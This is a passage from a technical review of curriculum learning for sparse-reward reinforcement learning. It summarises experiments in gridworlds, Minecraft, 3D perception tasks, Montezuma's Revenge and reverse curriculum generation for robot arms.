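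Mirsky, Shperberg and colleagues (2022), in *Task Factorization in Curriculum Learning*, used the same idea with far fewer stages. Their agent had to get from the first of four rooms to a goal in the last, and entering each new room took a different skill: getting past a wall, avoiding lava (which ends the episode), or opening a locked door with a key. The reward was 10 for reaching the goal and −0.005 for every other step. The agent started in the fourth room for 50,000 steps, then in the third for 500,000, then in the second and finally the first for a million each.

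They ran PPO five times with this curriculum and five times on the target task alone. Direct training showed no improvement in four of its five runs. With the curriculum, the agent solved the target task within a few thousand steps of starting to practise it, although its score on that task had fallen before then. In the third room it learned to stay well away from lava, but this didn't help it when it started from the first room until it had also learned the way to the third. The curriculum would therefore have seemed to be failing if judged halfway through by target performance alone.

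Four stages were enough because each added one new skill, and someone had to know the skills in advance to choose the starting positions. Mirsky and colleagues tried two other hand-made curricula, also with five runs each. In one, the agent had to walk beside a strip of lava while 60% of its actions were random. Direct training failed in two of five runs, whereas an agent that first practised for 300,000 steps without random actions learned the task. In the other, an 8×8 board held 30 randomly placed lava tiles. Direct training made no visible progress, but an agent that started with 3 lava tiles and faced 3 more every 600,000 steps improved steadily. None of these comparisons tested whether the order of the easier tasks mattered.

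### Hand-made and automatic orders

Chao and Lane tested the order of the curriculum in *Curriculum Learning for Vision-Grounded Instruction Following*. Their target task takes place in a MiniGrid house of two to four rooms with random furniture. In a quarter of episodes the agent must switch on a light or a television, and in the rest it must fetch one of 25 possible objects, such as a purple cup. Picking up the wrong object ends the episode in failure.

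Reducing the number of rooms or the variety of missions made the task easier. A curriculum could then add missions first, add rooms first, or alternate between them. All three beat a baseline that trained only on the target task, and alternating worked best. The agent trained for the same number of steps on every subtask. Of the four step counts tested, from 300,000 to 600,000, a moderate one worked best, because too few steps left a subtask half learned and too many wasted training.

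Chao and Lane used the alternating curriculum to compare three orders of the same subtasks, always with the target task last. Easy-to-hard and random orders performed about the same, while hard-to-easy gave a small gain over the baseline. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on easier tasks at all. This evidence is weak because the results are plotted curves with no stated number of runs. The best success rates were only around 60 to 70% after 5 million steps, so no schedule solved the task.

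The random order probably did well because the subtasks overlap. Each includes switching on appliances and moving between rooms, and none depends on another. The theoretical argument for ordering assumes that each task is a prerequisite for the next, so the agent can learn only one at a time. That assumption fits the four rooms of Mirsky and colleagues much better than a house where the agent can learn to fetch cups before or after pens.

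Chao and Lane also let a program, called the teacher, choose the subtasks. The teacher picks a subtask, the agent practises it for a few episodes, and the teacher receives the change in the agent's return since it last practised that subtask. The teacher then favours subtasks with the highest recent learning progress. They tried three ways of estimating progress: a running average, the slope of a line through the last few returns, and a random draw from recent changes. For the same number of training steps, all three matched the best hand-made curriculum and beat the baseline, and nobody had to search for a good path and pace.

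In this design, the teacher chooses a subtask less often when the agent gets worse at it, because its progress is negative. This could allow the forgetting that Kanitscheider and colleagues saw in Minecraft. The risk is smaller here because the subtasks overlap, so practising one maintains most of the skills needed for the others.

A schedule can also use competence, the agent's current success rate, instead of progress. CURATE (2025) does this by matching task difficulty to the agent's current ability. Competence is easier to measure because progress is a difference between two noisy estimates. But a rule that requires high competence before moving on can get stuck on a task where the success rate stays low even after training, like collecting jungle wood in Minecraft, while a rule based on progress moves on once the agent stops improving.

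### Subgoals from a language model

A schedule can also break up the target task itself instead of picking from a list of tasks. *Words as Beacons* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues, 2024) does this with a large language model, which receives the full map at the start of an episode and lists subgoals in order, such as a key, a locked door and finally a ball. The agent, which sees only the usual 7×7 tiles, gets the current subgoal as an extra input. When it achieves that subgoal, it moves on to the next.

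The agent also receives a reward of 0.2 × (1 − t/T) for reaching each subgoal, where t is the number of steps it took and T is the episode's step limit. Each subgoal is rewarded only once per episode, so the agent cannot earn more by repeating a pickup. The method therefore combines a curriculum with a dense reward.

Querying a language model in every training episode would be slow and expensive. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues instead asked three models for subgoals on 1,000 layouts of each of six MiniGrid tasks and compared the answers with correct subgoals from an oracle, such as a human expert. During training, a program added errors to the correct subgoals at the measured rates. When it had to name the right objects, Llama 3 70B got 98% of subgoals right in a small corridor with a locked door. In the hardest maze it got 49% right, and none of its 1,000 complete lists was correct.

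The paper reports convergence 30 to 200 times faster than recent baselines for sparse rewards, naming AMIGo and L-AMIGo. In these methods, a second network starts with no knowledge of the game and learns to propose goals while the agent trains. The training curves include neither method. They compare the three language models with perfect subgoals from the oracle, over five runs each, so the speed-up is relative to results from elsewhere. It also doesn't account for some of the help the new method receives: a teacher that knows the whole map, a pretrained language model, and an expert who supplies correct subgoals for thousands of layouts.

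An ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time, shows that nearly all the gain comes from the extra reward for reaching subgoals. When the agent saw the subgoals but earned nothing for reaching them, it failed to learn the longer tasks and solved only two of the shorter ones. When it earned the rewards but never saw the subgoals, it learned about as well as with both. The agent therefore needs no language model after training.

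The form of the subgoal also mattered, sometimes more than the choice of language model. Telling the agent which object to look for worked better than giving it the object's relative position. In the largest corridor, even perfectly accurate positions failed, because the direct line to the object often ran through a wall. The model with the worst accuracy there, DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model, still produced the fastest learning. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that some of its wrong subgoals were closer to the agent than the right ones, so the agent was rewarded sooner.

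### Turning learned skills into single actions

An agent can also keep what it learns on short tasks as reusable skills. Yang and Maggioni (2026) did this in *Multi-level meta-reinforcement learning with skill-based curriculum*, using MazeBase+, a more complex variant of the gridworld MazeBase. The target task is to pick up an object in a house whose rooms are separated by three locked doors, each with its own key. Attempts to open a door succeed 90% of the time.

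The agent solves four tasks in order. It learns to move within a room, to move through the whole house with every door open, to fetch a key and open a door, and finally to solve the full task. Each solved task gives the agent a skill, such as going to a named place, that it can use as a single action in later tasks. At the top level the agent chooses among four options: open the first, second or third door, or take the object.

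Counting a room crossing as a single action directly shortens the horizon. Yang and Maggioni solve each task with value iteration, which uses the known rules of the environment to compute the value of every state, passing reward back one action at a time. The number of passes grows with the number of actions between the start and the goal, so it grows with the number of rooms instead of the number of tiles. The same effect should help an agent that learns from experience with one-step updates.

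Solving the target task took far fewer passes with the skills than with ordinary value iteration from scratch, and no pass took more computation. The reduction was larger on a second house with the doors, keys and object rearranged. The agent could reuse its skills for moving within a room and opening a door, and had to relearn only the routes between rooms. Without the key-and-door skill, it would have needed at least three times as many passes. In a third house, two keys lay side by side, so the agent's learned habit of opening a door right after fetching its key was inefficient. Further refinement at the lowest level corrected the route, and the method still needed fewer passes than the baseline.

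These results don't show that the curriculum solves the problem of rare rewards. Value iteration uses the environment's exact rules, so it involves no exploration or sampling, and there are no repeated runs to compare. Ordinary value iteration is the only baseline. Yang and Maggioni argue that comparing running times with other methods for learning skills would be unfair, and they leave learning by trial and error to a later paper. The teacher also supplies a lot of knowledge, including which tasks to solve, which skills to reuse and which parts of the state each skill needs.

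### Many mazes and many goals

Most of the experiments above concern one target task. In another common set-up, the agent must handle any layout a program can generate, and the curriculum determines which layouts it practises on. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method called PATH on MiniGrid mazes. Each path through its curriculum starts with an empty room, and each step adds one to five wall blocks. To keep the comparison fair, the steps follow the editing procedure of ACCEL, an earlier method that also builds hard mazes by modifying easy ones.

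After 20,000 updates, across five runs of each method, PATH solved 99.4% of 1,000 random mazes it had not trained on, and every other method solved more than 95%. Final performance on random mazes is therefore close to its ceiling whichever curriculum the agent follows, so it can no longer distinguish good curricula from adequate ones.

Craftax, an expanded version of the survival game Crafter, is much harder. The agent explores a randomly generated world, gathers materials, makes tools, fights and tries to stay alive, and many achievements require others first. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) trains an agent on both generated levels and the standard game, and compares it with a baseline that has no curriculum. Both agents use PPO with a transformer as memory. Steps on the generated levels count towards the training budget, and the paper scores every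 agent on the same 1,024 unseen worlds.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) makes the reward in Craftax as sparse as possible by replacing the game's own rewards with 256 separate goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 when the agent achieves it and nothing before. The agent can achieve some goals immediately, but others require a long chain of earlier achievements. A language model helps choose the next goal by estimating whether the agent can achieve it yet and how much it would help with later ones.

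Success rates and learning progress cannot provide the second judgement. Two goals may be equally learnable at a given point in training, but making a pickaxe makes dozens of later goals possible, while another achievement may lead to none. The choice of goals also matters more because there are so many, and uniform sampling would give each one only 0.4% of the episodes.

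## Experiments in first-person 3D worlds

Agents in first-person 3D worlds usually learn from camera images, and the simulators are slower than gridworlds, so researchers can do fewer runs. Much of the evidence comes from Minecraft, where getting one item can require a long chain of others. A player needs wood to make a wooden pickaxe, the wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds.

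### A teacher that follows the learning curve

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier automatic teacher for 3D mazes that closely resembles the one Chao and Lane used in their gridworld house. It treats each subtask as a slot machine whose payouts drift over time, and chooses which one to play. The payout is the change in the agent's score on that subtask, as it was for Chao and Lane's teacher. If the score goes from 0 to 30 to 80, the payouts are 30 and 50, which add up to the final score of 80. Maximizing the total payout therefore also maximizes the sum of the final scores across all the subtasks. Rewarding the teacher only for the score on the target task would not work, because the agent has no success there at first and the teacher's own reward would be sparse.

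In the mazes, the teacher works as follows:

1. For each subtask, it keeps the agent's scores from a window of 10,000 steps.
2. It fits a straight line through those scores. The slope is its estimate of learning progress.
3. It updates a running average of the slopes, Q ← α × slope + (1 − α) × Q, where α is a number between 0 and 1.
4. It picks the subtask with the largest absolute value of Q. One time in ten it picks at random instead, so that it notices when a task that used to be too hard becomes learnable.

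Using the absolute value of the slope protects against forgetting. When the agent gets worse at a subtask, the slope is negative but its absolute value is large, so the teacher assigns that subtask again. Matiisen and colleagues also trained a network on a supervised task, adding long numbers, where using the absolute value improved almost every version of the teacher.

Each maze is a chain of rooms with a target block at the end. A wall with a doorway or a pool of lava with a bridge separates each room from the next. The five lessons are a single room, two rooms with lava between them, two rooms with a wall between them, three rooms with both obstacles, and four rooms with lava and walls in random order. The agent sees a colour image of 40 by 30 pixels. It gains 1,000 points for touching the target, loses 0.1 for each move, and loses 1,000 for dying in lava or running out of time. This reward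 is sparse in effect, since an agent that never reaches the target loses 1,000 points in every episode, however close it came. Such an agent can improve its score only by making fewer moves, most easily by walking into the lava.

An agent trained only on the four-room maze made no progress, and one trained on all five mazes, sampled uniformly, progressed slowly. A hand-made schedule spent 200,000 steps on the first maze, 400,000 on each of the next three and 600,000 on the last, and the agent reached acceptable performance on the last maze. The automatic teacher did about as well, and Matiisen and colleagues reported that it learned roughly ten times as fast as uniform sampling. Order matters here because the mazes build on one another, as the four rooms of Mirsky and colleagues do. Order mattered much less in the addition task when the teacher could choose the lengths of the two numbers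 separately. Uniform sampling was then competitive, probably because many combinations of lengths were learnable at once.

The maze results are weaker because Matiisen and colleagues discarded some unsuccessful runs and the teacher chose only among mazes that people had designed for it. The first lesson was too easy, since the agent could earn almost the same reward by driving backwards in circles until it hit the target. Adding a penalty for moving backwards usually fixed the problem, but some runs still failed. The curves average three successful runs for each schedule, so they show how fast the agent learns when training works, but little about how often it works.

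### "Simon Says": 107 items in Minecraft

Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI applied learning progress to 107 tasks in Minecraft. In their setup, called "Simon Says", the agent is asked for one item, such as a torch or a golden sword. It earns a reward of 1 if it obtains that item within five minutes (1,500 steps), and nothing for any other item. It then receives a new request in the same world. The episode ends after 30 minutes, when the agent dies, or when it fails two requests in a row. Half of all new episodes begin with the items the agent held at the end of the previous one, so it doesn't have to gather everything again.

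The agent learns with PPO from 64-by-64-pixel images and a list of what it is carrying. Kanitscheider and colleagues count an item as learned if the agent obtains it in more than 5% of the attempts in which it is the requested item. The threshold is low because they wanted an agent that can obtain many items, even if unreliably. The comparison covers about 50,000 optimisation steps, or about 860 million decisions, equal to more than five years of play.

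| Training scheme | Items learned (of 107) | What the agent can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 17 | Some surface items, such as dirt, saplings and wooden tools |
| Uniform sampling, fixed bonus for new items | 43 | Almost all surface items, stone tools, a few iron items |
| Uniform sampling, bonus only for unlearned items | about 70 | All surface and stone items, most iron and redstone items |
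| Learning-progress curriculum, gains only, same bonus | 79 at its peak | Similar, with repeated collapses |
| Learning-progress curriculum, gains and losses, same bonus | 82 | Also half of the gold items and a few diamond items |

With uniform sampling alone, the agent stopped improving early. Each item was requested in less than 1% of attempts, so the agent seldom earned anything for a difficult one. The agent earns the bonus for any new item, whether or not it was requested. Each further copy of the same item earns half as much as the one before. A copy counts only if the agent holds more of that item than at any earlier point in the episode, so the agent cannot collect the bonus repeatedly by dropping an item and picking it up again.

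A fixed bonus distracts the agent later in training. An agent that can already make 40 items may earn more by making all of them again in each episode than by attempting the difficult item it was asked to make. Ng and colleagues identified this risk in extra rewards that do not come from a potential function. Kanitscheider and colleagues reduced it by giving the bonus only for items with a success rate below 10%, which let them make the bonus ten times larger without diverting the agent to easy items.

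#### Measuring learning progress

The curriculum needs to know how fast the success rate on each item is changing, but it can observe only individual successes and failures. The obvious method is to measure the success rate twice, an interval Δt apart, and divide the difference by Δt. The expected squared error of this estimate is approximately

2σ² / (nΔt²) + (μ″)²Δt² / 4

where n is the number of attempts in each measurement, σ² is the variance of a single attempt, and μ″ measures how sharply the true learning curve bends. The first term comes from random noise and shrinks as the interval gets longer. The second comes from treating a curve as a straight line, and it grows with the interval. Suppose the success rate is about 10% and each measurement uses 200 attempts. The difference between two measurements is then typically wrong by three percentage points, so a real rise from 10% to 12%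 would be invisible. Waiting longer helps until the measurement starts to miss recent changes.

Kanitscheider and colleagues use the whole history instead of two snapshots. They keep a fast average that follows the measured success rate and a slow average that follows the fast one. Both have a time scale of 1,250 optimisation steps. Learning progress is the difference between them:

progress = |f(fast average) − f(slow average)|

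If we ignore f, a steadily rising success rate leaves the slow average 1,250 steps behind the fast one, so a rise of one percentage point every 100 steps produces a gap of 12.5 points. When the success rate levels off, the slow average catches up and the gap closes. A task stuck at 20%, such as collecting jungle wood, ends up with zero progress, and the curriculum stops spending time on it.

The function f gives extra weight to tasks with low success rates:

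f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1 × (1 − 2p))

With this function, an improvement from 10% to 20% counts about eight times as much as one from 60% to 70%. This suits the goal of learning many items. The extra weight on low success rates also partly corrects for the delay in the averages, because the success rate is lowest when the agent starts to learn a task. The curriculum then gives about 90% of its samples to the 20% of items with the most progress.

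#### Forgetting in cycles

When Kanitscheider and colleagues counted only improvements as progress, the number of learned items repeatedly collapsed and recovered. In their explanation, an agent that can mine underground gets slightly better at collecting saplings, so the curriculum assigns saplings more often. The agent then spends more time on the surface and improves at other surface items, and the curriculum assigns those more often too. Meanwhile the agent loses its ability to find underground items, but the curriculum doesn't correct for this because it counts only gains. Since only 24 of the 107 items come from the surface, the total drops sharply.

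After another 1,000 to 2,000 optimisation steps, the curriculum detects some improvement on underground items and the agent relearns them quickly, which suggests that the network had kept much of the skill. Counting losses as well as gains prevented the collapses, because the curriculum then assigned an underground item as soon as the agent's success rate on it began to fall. Occasional practice was enough to maintain what the agent had learned.

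#### How much came from the schedule

The agent learned 17 items with uniform sampling and no bonus, and 82 with the curriculum and the bonus. Most of that gain came from the bonus. Adding its two forms to uniform sampling raised the number of items by about 53, and switching to the curriculum while keeping the better bonus added about 12 more. Those extra items were the hardest ones, further along the chain of prerequisites. With the curriculum, the agent also learned every item that it learned under any other scheme.

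The experiment did not test the curriculum without a bonus, so it does not show how well the curriculum would work with the sparse reward alone. The curriculum and the bonus probably reinforce each other. When the curriculum requests iron pickaxes more often, the agent more often has one in hand, and it can then stumble on an item that requires the pickaxe and collect the bonus for that item. Each scheme was also run only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. Kanitscheider and colleagues report that the results varied little between runs, but they published the study as partial work, without comparisons against other curriculum methods.

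### Diamonds without a task curriculum

Agents have since reached diamonds in Minecraft without any schedule of tasks. The best-known example is Dreamer, from *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and trains its policy on imagined sequences of about 15 steps. A value network estimates the rewards after those steps. Each episode takes place in a new random world and lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. In all ten training runs, the agent found a diamond within 100 million steps. Three other methods, including PPO, never found one, although some got as far as the iron pickaxe. Each Dreamer run took nine days on one graphics processor.

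Dreamer had no curriculum, but it received rewards for intermediate steps as well as for reaching the goal. The preprint of the same work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), lists 12 items that earn a reward, in order: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The agent also receives a record of the items it has already obtained in the episode. Hafner and colleagues call these rewards sparse, which they are compared with rewards that arrive every second, but this report counts them as dense because they mark each stage on the way to the diamond.

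Dreamer relies heavily on the milestone rewards because it discounts future rewards. With γ = 0.997, the agent looks ahead 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of play. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to get a diamond. Discounted over that many steps, a reward of 1 is worth about 10⁻³¹, so a reward for the diamond alone would have practically no effect on what the agent does at the start of an episode, even after several successes. With the milestones, the next reward is usually much closer.

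The other methods also received the milestone rewards and none found a diamond, so those rewards alone were not sufficient. Hafner and colleagues credit Dreamer's success across many tasks mainly to its world model, which learns from every image and not only from rewards. They also made the game easier for all the methods by letting the agent craft an item with one action and break blocks faster than a normal player. They sped up block breaking because a policy that picks actions at random would almost never hold down a button for hundreds of steps in a row.

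*ARM-FM* (2025) tested the effect of milestone rewards more directly in Craftium, a faster game in the style of Minecraft. The agent had to mine a diamond in a new random world each episode, after gathering wood, stone and iron in that order. When only the diamond earned a reward, PPO made negligible progress. It consistently learned the full sequence when the researchers added a reward machine, a diagram of subtasks that gives a reward as the agent moves from one to the next. A foundation model, a large network with broad pretraining, generated the diagram. This result matches the gridworld study by Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues, which found that much of the benefit of subgoals from a language model came from the reward for each stage.

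### From diamonds to the Ender Dragon

Other agents avoid the exploration problem by learning from recordings of people who have already found diamonds. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds after training only on recorded experience. It outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, with a hundredth of the data. According to *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), Dreamer 4 obtains a diamond in only 0.7% of episodes, and a newer agent called Mirror does so in 5.5%. Mirror first plans in video, then uses a second model, trained on 3,000 hours of human play, to turn the planned video into actions. For comparison, people given 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe collected diamonds in 15% of episodes.

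In October 2026, a team of four copies of a general-purpose coding model finished Minecraft (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). Their one goal was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. This took 13 dependent steps, of which making a diamond pickaxe was not the hardest. The agents had no curriculum, no rewards along the way and no strategy guide. They divided the work themselves, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

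 The slowest stretch was the last one, since the fight with the dragon took nearly 14 of the 27 hours.

This run involved no reinforcement learning on Minecraft, so it doesn't show that an agent can learn such a task from a reward at the end. The model had already learned a lot about the game from its training data, including which items depend on which. An earlier system, Voyager, also had a language model write programs for Minecraft, but it followed an automatic curriculum, while the Gemini agents could work out a suitable order of tasks for themselves.

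The agents also made far fewer decisions than a player at the keyboard would, because they acted by writing programs, such as one that walks to a place and mines all the iron nearby. A typical program ran for about half a minute. Each agent wrote only about 700 programs in 27 hours of play, which is nearly two million steps at 20 steps a second. The programs also received the exact positions of blocks and creatures, even behind solid rock. Faldor and colleagues note that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder, that the game was on its Easy setting, and that a single run cannot show how reliable the method is.

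### Learning to compare two objects

A curriculum can also help when the task is short and the difficulty lies in perception. Solbach and Tsotsos (2025), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design*, built a simulated room in the Unity game engine with two block-like objects in the middle. The agent looks at them from different places and then answers "same" or "different". The objects come in three levels of complexity, and one may be rotated by 0°, 90° or 180° relative to the other. The reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with small penalties for looking away from the objects or choosing a viewpoint outside the room.

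Solbach and Tsotsos compared direct training with two lesson plans, all using PPO. Direct training mixed every object complexity and rotation in random order. Both plans had 13 lessons, moving from easy to hard objects and ending with the full mixture. The naive plan always introduced rotations in the order 0°, 90°, 180°. The other plan was based on how accurately people had done the same task with real objects, and it began with 90° for medium and hard objects. Solbach and Tsotsos also varied the number of positions the agent could look from.

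| Viewpoints | Direct training | Naive lessons | Lessons based on human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94.1% | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| 12 | about 50% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 24 | about 50% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| 48 | about 50% | 0% | 78.6% |
| 72 | about 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 96 | about 50% | 0% | 50% |

Compared with the 50% expected from guessing, direct training learned only the smallest version. People in the original experiment averaged 93.8%. When the agent could move freely around the room, direct training and the human-based lessons both scored 0%. Two methods that imitate human behaviour, trained on 791 recorded human trials, failed at every size.

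An agent that guesses is rewarded half the time, so rare rewards cannot explain why direct training failed. Until the agent can compare the shapes, its reward depends on luck and gives it little information about which viewpoints are useful. The problem is therefore closer to credit assignment than to exploration. Simple objects in the same orientation make the comparison easier to learn, and the agent can then extend it to harder cases. Because the target task is a uniform mixture of the lessons, comparing direct training with the curriculum also tests the effect of lesson order, and here the agent learned only when the lessons were in order.

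The evidence for the human-based plan is weaker. At 6, 12 and 24 viewpoints, it beat the naive plan by about one percentage point or less. The difference was large at 48 viewpoints, but Solbach and Tsotsos trained each configuration 12 times and left out the runs that failed to learn, so the averages don't show how often each plan succeeds. Forgetting was also a problem. In one run with the naive plan, the average reward suddenly fell to zero late in training.

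The agent also found a shortcut. In the version with 12 viewpoints, the best agent chose the same viewpoint, from which it could see both objects at once, in 44.5% of its decisions. People usually look at one object and then the other, which requires them to remember the first. High accuracy in this task therefore doesn't mean that the agent learned the human strategy from the curriculum.

### A curriculum against curiosity

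A curriculum brings the reward closer to the agent. Curiosity methods give the agent an extra reward for exploring, usually in proportion to how badly it predicted the result of its own action. *Learning to Generalise in Sparse Reward Navigation Environments* (Jeewa, Pillay and Jembere, 2020) compared the two approaches and their combination. The agent had to find a distant target in a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and a small penalty for every step. The mazes were also built in Unity, but the agent received its own position, the target's position, and readings from short rays that detect walls in eight directions, with no camera image.

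The curriculum started in a small space with at most one obstacle. When the average reward over 5,000 episodes reached a threshold, the agent moved on to mazes of the same size, and then to a larger space, where the sequence repeated. The curiosity agent trained in the largest mazes throughout. In both setups, the agent and the target started each episode in random places, so the target was sometimes close by chance. All three methods used PPO for 20 million steps, with five runs each.

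All three methods (the curriculum, curiosity, and the two combined) learned to find distant targets in the training mazes, but the curriculum agent learned faster than the curiosity agent in every run. On easier unseen mazes, all three performed about equally well. The curriculum did best on the difficult ones. When the researchers rotated five difficult training mazes by 90°, the curriculum and the combination each solved two, and curiosity solved one. Only the curriculum agent solved a spiral-shaped maze, where the agent has to move away from the target for a long time.

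Adding a curiosity reward to the curriculum didn't help, and it made the agent slower on the difficult mazes. The learning curves with and without curiosity were nearly identical, probably because the curriculum already supplied enough reward. In "Simon Says" an exploration bonus helped far more. It rewarded the agent for a list of useful items, many of them needed to get others, whereas a curiosity reward is given for anything the agent fails to predict. Jeewa and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for getting closer to the target, but it then failed to go around obstacles.

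The tests on new mazes used only the best of each method's five runs, and some groups contained only three mazes, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. No agent trained on a random mixture of maze sizes, so the study cannot separate the effect of including small mazes from the effect of ordering the mazes.

### Longer routes through real images

In *Learning Deployable Navigation Policies at Kilometer Scale from a Single Traversal*, Bruce, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2018) used a similar curriculum with images of a real place. They drove a robot once around a university campus and through two buildings, and turned the recording into a map of 2,099 locations one metre apart. A simulated agent was then given a picture of its goal, moved through the recorded images, and received a reward of 1 only when it reached that exact location.

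At first, the goals were at most 5 metres away. Each time the agent succeeded in 80% of its attempts, the limit increased, until it reached 403 metres, the length of the shortest route between the two locations farthest apart. The agent's routes through the recorded images were on average 1.35 times as long as the shortest possible routes. Three weeks after the recording, Bruce and colleagues put the policy on the real robot without further training. It reached the goal in 10 of 11 trips, but its routes were on average 2.4 times as long as the shortest possible, partly because the light, the weather and the people on campus had changed.

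The learning curves show that a reward given only at the goal can be enough to learn routes of several hundred metres when the distance grows with the agent's ability. They don't measure how much the curriculum contributed, because all three image-processing methods they compare used the same curriculum.

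## Experiments that change the starting point, the goal or the time limit

Bruce and colleagues trained their navigation agent on the same campus map throughout and increased only the distance to its goal. Other curricula also leave the target task unchanged and shorten the way to its reward by starting the agent closer to the goal, giving it nearer goals, or ending the episode early.

### Backwards through one recorded game

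Salimans and Chen built a curriculum of starting points for Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in which random play almost never earns a reward. They recorded a single game as a demonstration. They were novice players, so they used a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes, and they reached 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of playing time. The agent then trained as follows:

1. A central program sets a restart point near the end of the recording.
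2. Each of 1,024 copies of the agent begins an episode at a random moment in a short stretch of the recording that ends at the restart point.
3. The agent plays on from there. An attempt succeeds if the agent scores at least as many points as the demonstrator did from the same moment onwards.
4. PPO updates the policy, using only the game's own rewards.
5. When at least 20% of attempts succeed, the program moves the restart point back.
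6. Training ends when the restart point reaches the beginning of the game.

In the first room, for example, the agent learns to jump for the key, then to climb the ladder that leads to it, and last to leap over the skull. The recording supplies only starting points and a score to match. The agent doesn't learn to imitate the demonstrator, so it can find a better way to play.

The 20% threshold is reasonable, though far below the 90% that Srinivasan and colleagues used in gridworlds. A success here means playing the rest of the game as well as the demonstrator, which is much harder than getting the newest step right. One success in five attempts also provides plenty of successful attempts for each update.

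The trained agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes of play. The best earlier result that Salimans and Chen list is 41,098, from an agent that learned by watching YouTube videos. Their agent beat its demonstration by collecting more diamonds, and it also used a key that neither researcher had known would reappear after a while. Training took 128 graphics processors two weeks and about 50 billion frames, or about 26 years of play at normal speed. Because the run needed so much computing, Salimans and Chen could not repeat it to see how reliably the method works.

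Salimans and Chen found it essential to move the restart point gradually from the end of the demonstration towards the beginning. An earlier method for Atari games also restarted episodes from recorded states, but without this gradual movement, and they got hardly any benefit from using a demonstration that way. They also tried moving the restart point on a fixed timetable, but on difficult games such as Montezuma's Revenge, good results required adjusting it to the agent's success.

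The agent's high score depends on the game unfolding much as it did in training. Montezuma's Revenge has no randomness, and the trained agent chose its actions almost deterministically. When Salimans and Chen made the game repeat the previous action 25% of the time, the average score fell to about 10,000. Replacing 1% of the agent's actions with random ones instead lowered it to 8,400. Human players also lose points under these changes, though fewer. Delaying the start by up to 30 idle steps had little effect on the score. The agent had apparently learned one route through the game and could not reliably return to it after a mistake.

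The method worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. Part of the trouble may be vision, since Salimans and Chen found these games hard to play on the small, low-resolution screen that the agent sees. The other part is the difficulty of choosing how random the agent's actions should be. With too much randomness, the agent makes too many mistakes to match the demonstrator over a whole game, but with too little, it stops discovering improvements. Salimans and Chen found a balance through careful tuning on Montezuma's Revenge, but on Gravitar and Pitfall they found no settings that carried the agent through the full curriculum.

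### Outwards from the finished state

A curriculum of starting points does not need a recording. The method of Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, needs only one example of the finished state, such as a key already in place in its lock. It begins there and works outwards:

1. From the current starting states, the simulator runs short random walks of 50 actions and saves every state along the way, until it has 10,000.
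2. The method picks 200 of these as new starts and adds 100 old ones, so that the agent does not forget them.
3. The agent trains from these 300 starts for a few updates.
4. The method keeps the starts from which the agent reached the goal in 10% to 90% of attempts, and returns to step 1 with those.

An agent that succeeds from a starting position less than 10% of the time rarely gets a reward, and one that succeeds more than 90% of the time has little left to learn there. Florensa and colleagues generate new starting positions by having the agent take random actions, because positions chosen at random are often physically impossible. For example, a small random change to the joint angles of a seven-jointed arm can put its hand inside the object it is working on.

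The tests used two mazes and two tasks for a simulated arm. In one arm task, the robot has to place a ring on a tight-fitting peg. In the other, it has to insert a key, turn it, push it in and turn it back. The only reward is for reaching the finished state, and in the final test the ring or key may start anywhere within 40 cm of its final position.

The baseline used the same learning algorithm but trained on a uniform mixture of the test starts. In about 14% of these starts for the ring task, the ring is already on the peg, and in 22% of those for the key task, the key is somewhere in the keyhole, so the baseline also practiced from easy starts. It still reached the goal in only about 10% of attempts on the ring task and 2% on the key task, and its successes came from starts very close to the goal. The reverse curriculum learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts. The improvement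 therefore came from the schedule, not just from including easy starts.

The method's gain could come from spreading the starts outwards from the goal, from keeping only starts of medium difficulty, or from both. When Florensa and colleagues removed the difficulty rule, the agent learned more slowly but still beat the baseline, so both parts contributed.

In one of the mazes, the baseline often learned to reach the goal from one side only. Early in training, a batch of attempts contained very few successes. If these all happened to come from the same side, the update taught the agent to move in the same direction from everywhere. An agent makes the same mistake when it credits useless actions after three or four lucky successes. Starting attempts on all sides of the goal makes this mistake less likely.

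Florensa and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for distance from the finished state. The penalty made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened results on the key task, where moving straight towards the finished position is often wrong.

The method mainly requires that the simulator can place the robot in any state and that random actions can lead from the goal back to every start that matters. Assembly tasks usually meet the second requirement, but tasks that involve breaking or spilling something do not. Even when the requirement is met, random actions may take very long to reach some states. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) gives this as its reason for returning to sampling starts along a demonstration. Chiu, Lee and colleagues point out in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* (2021) that the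 starts from one round may be a lopsided sample, so the policy overfits to them or the curriculum spreads slowly. They trained several agents in parallel and periodically exchanged the networks that estimate value, which improved final performance and speed.

### Sharing control with a demonstrator

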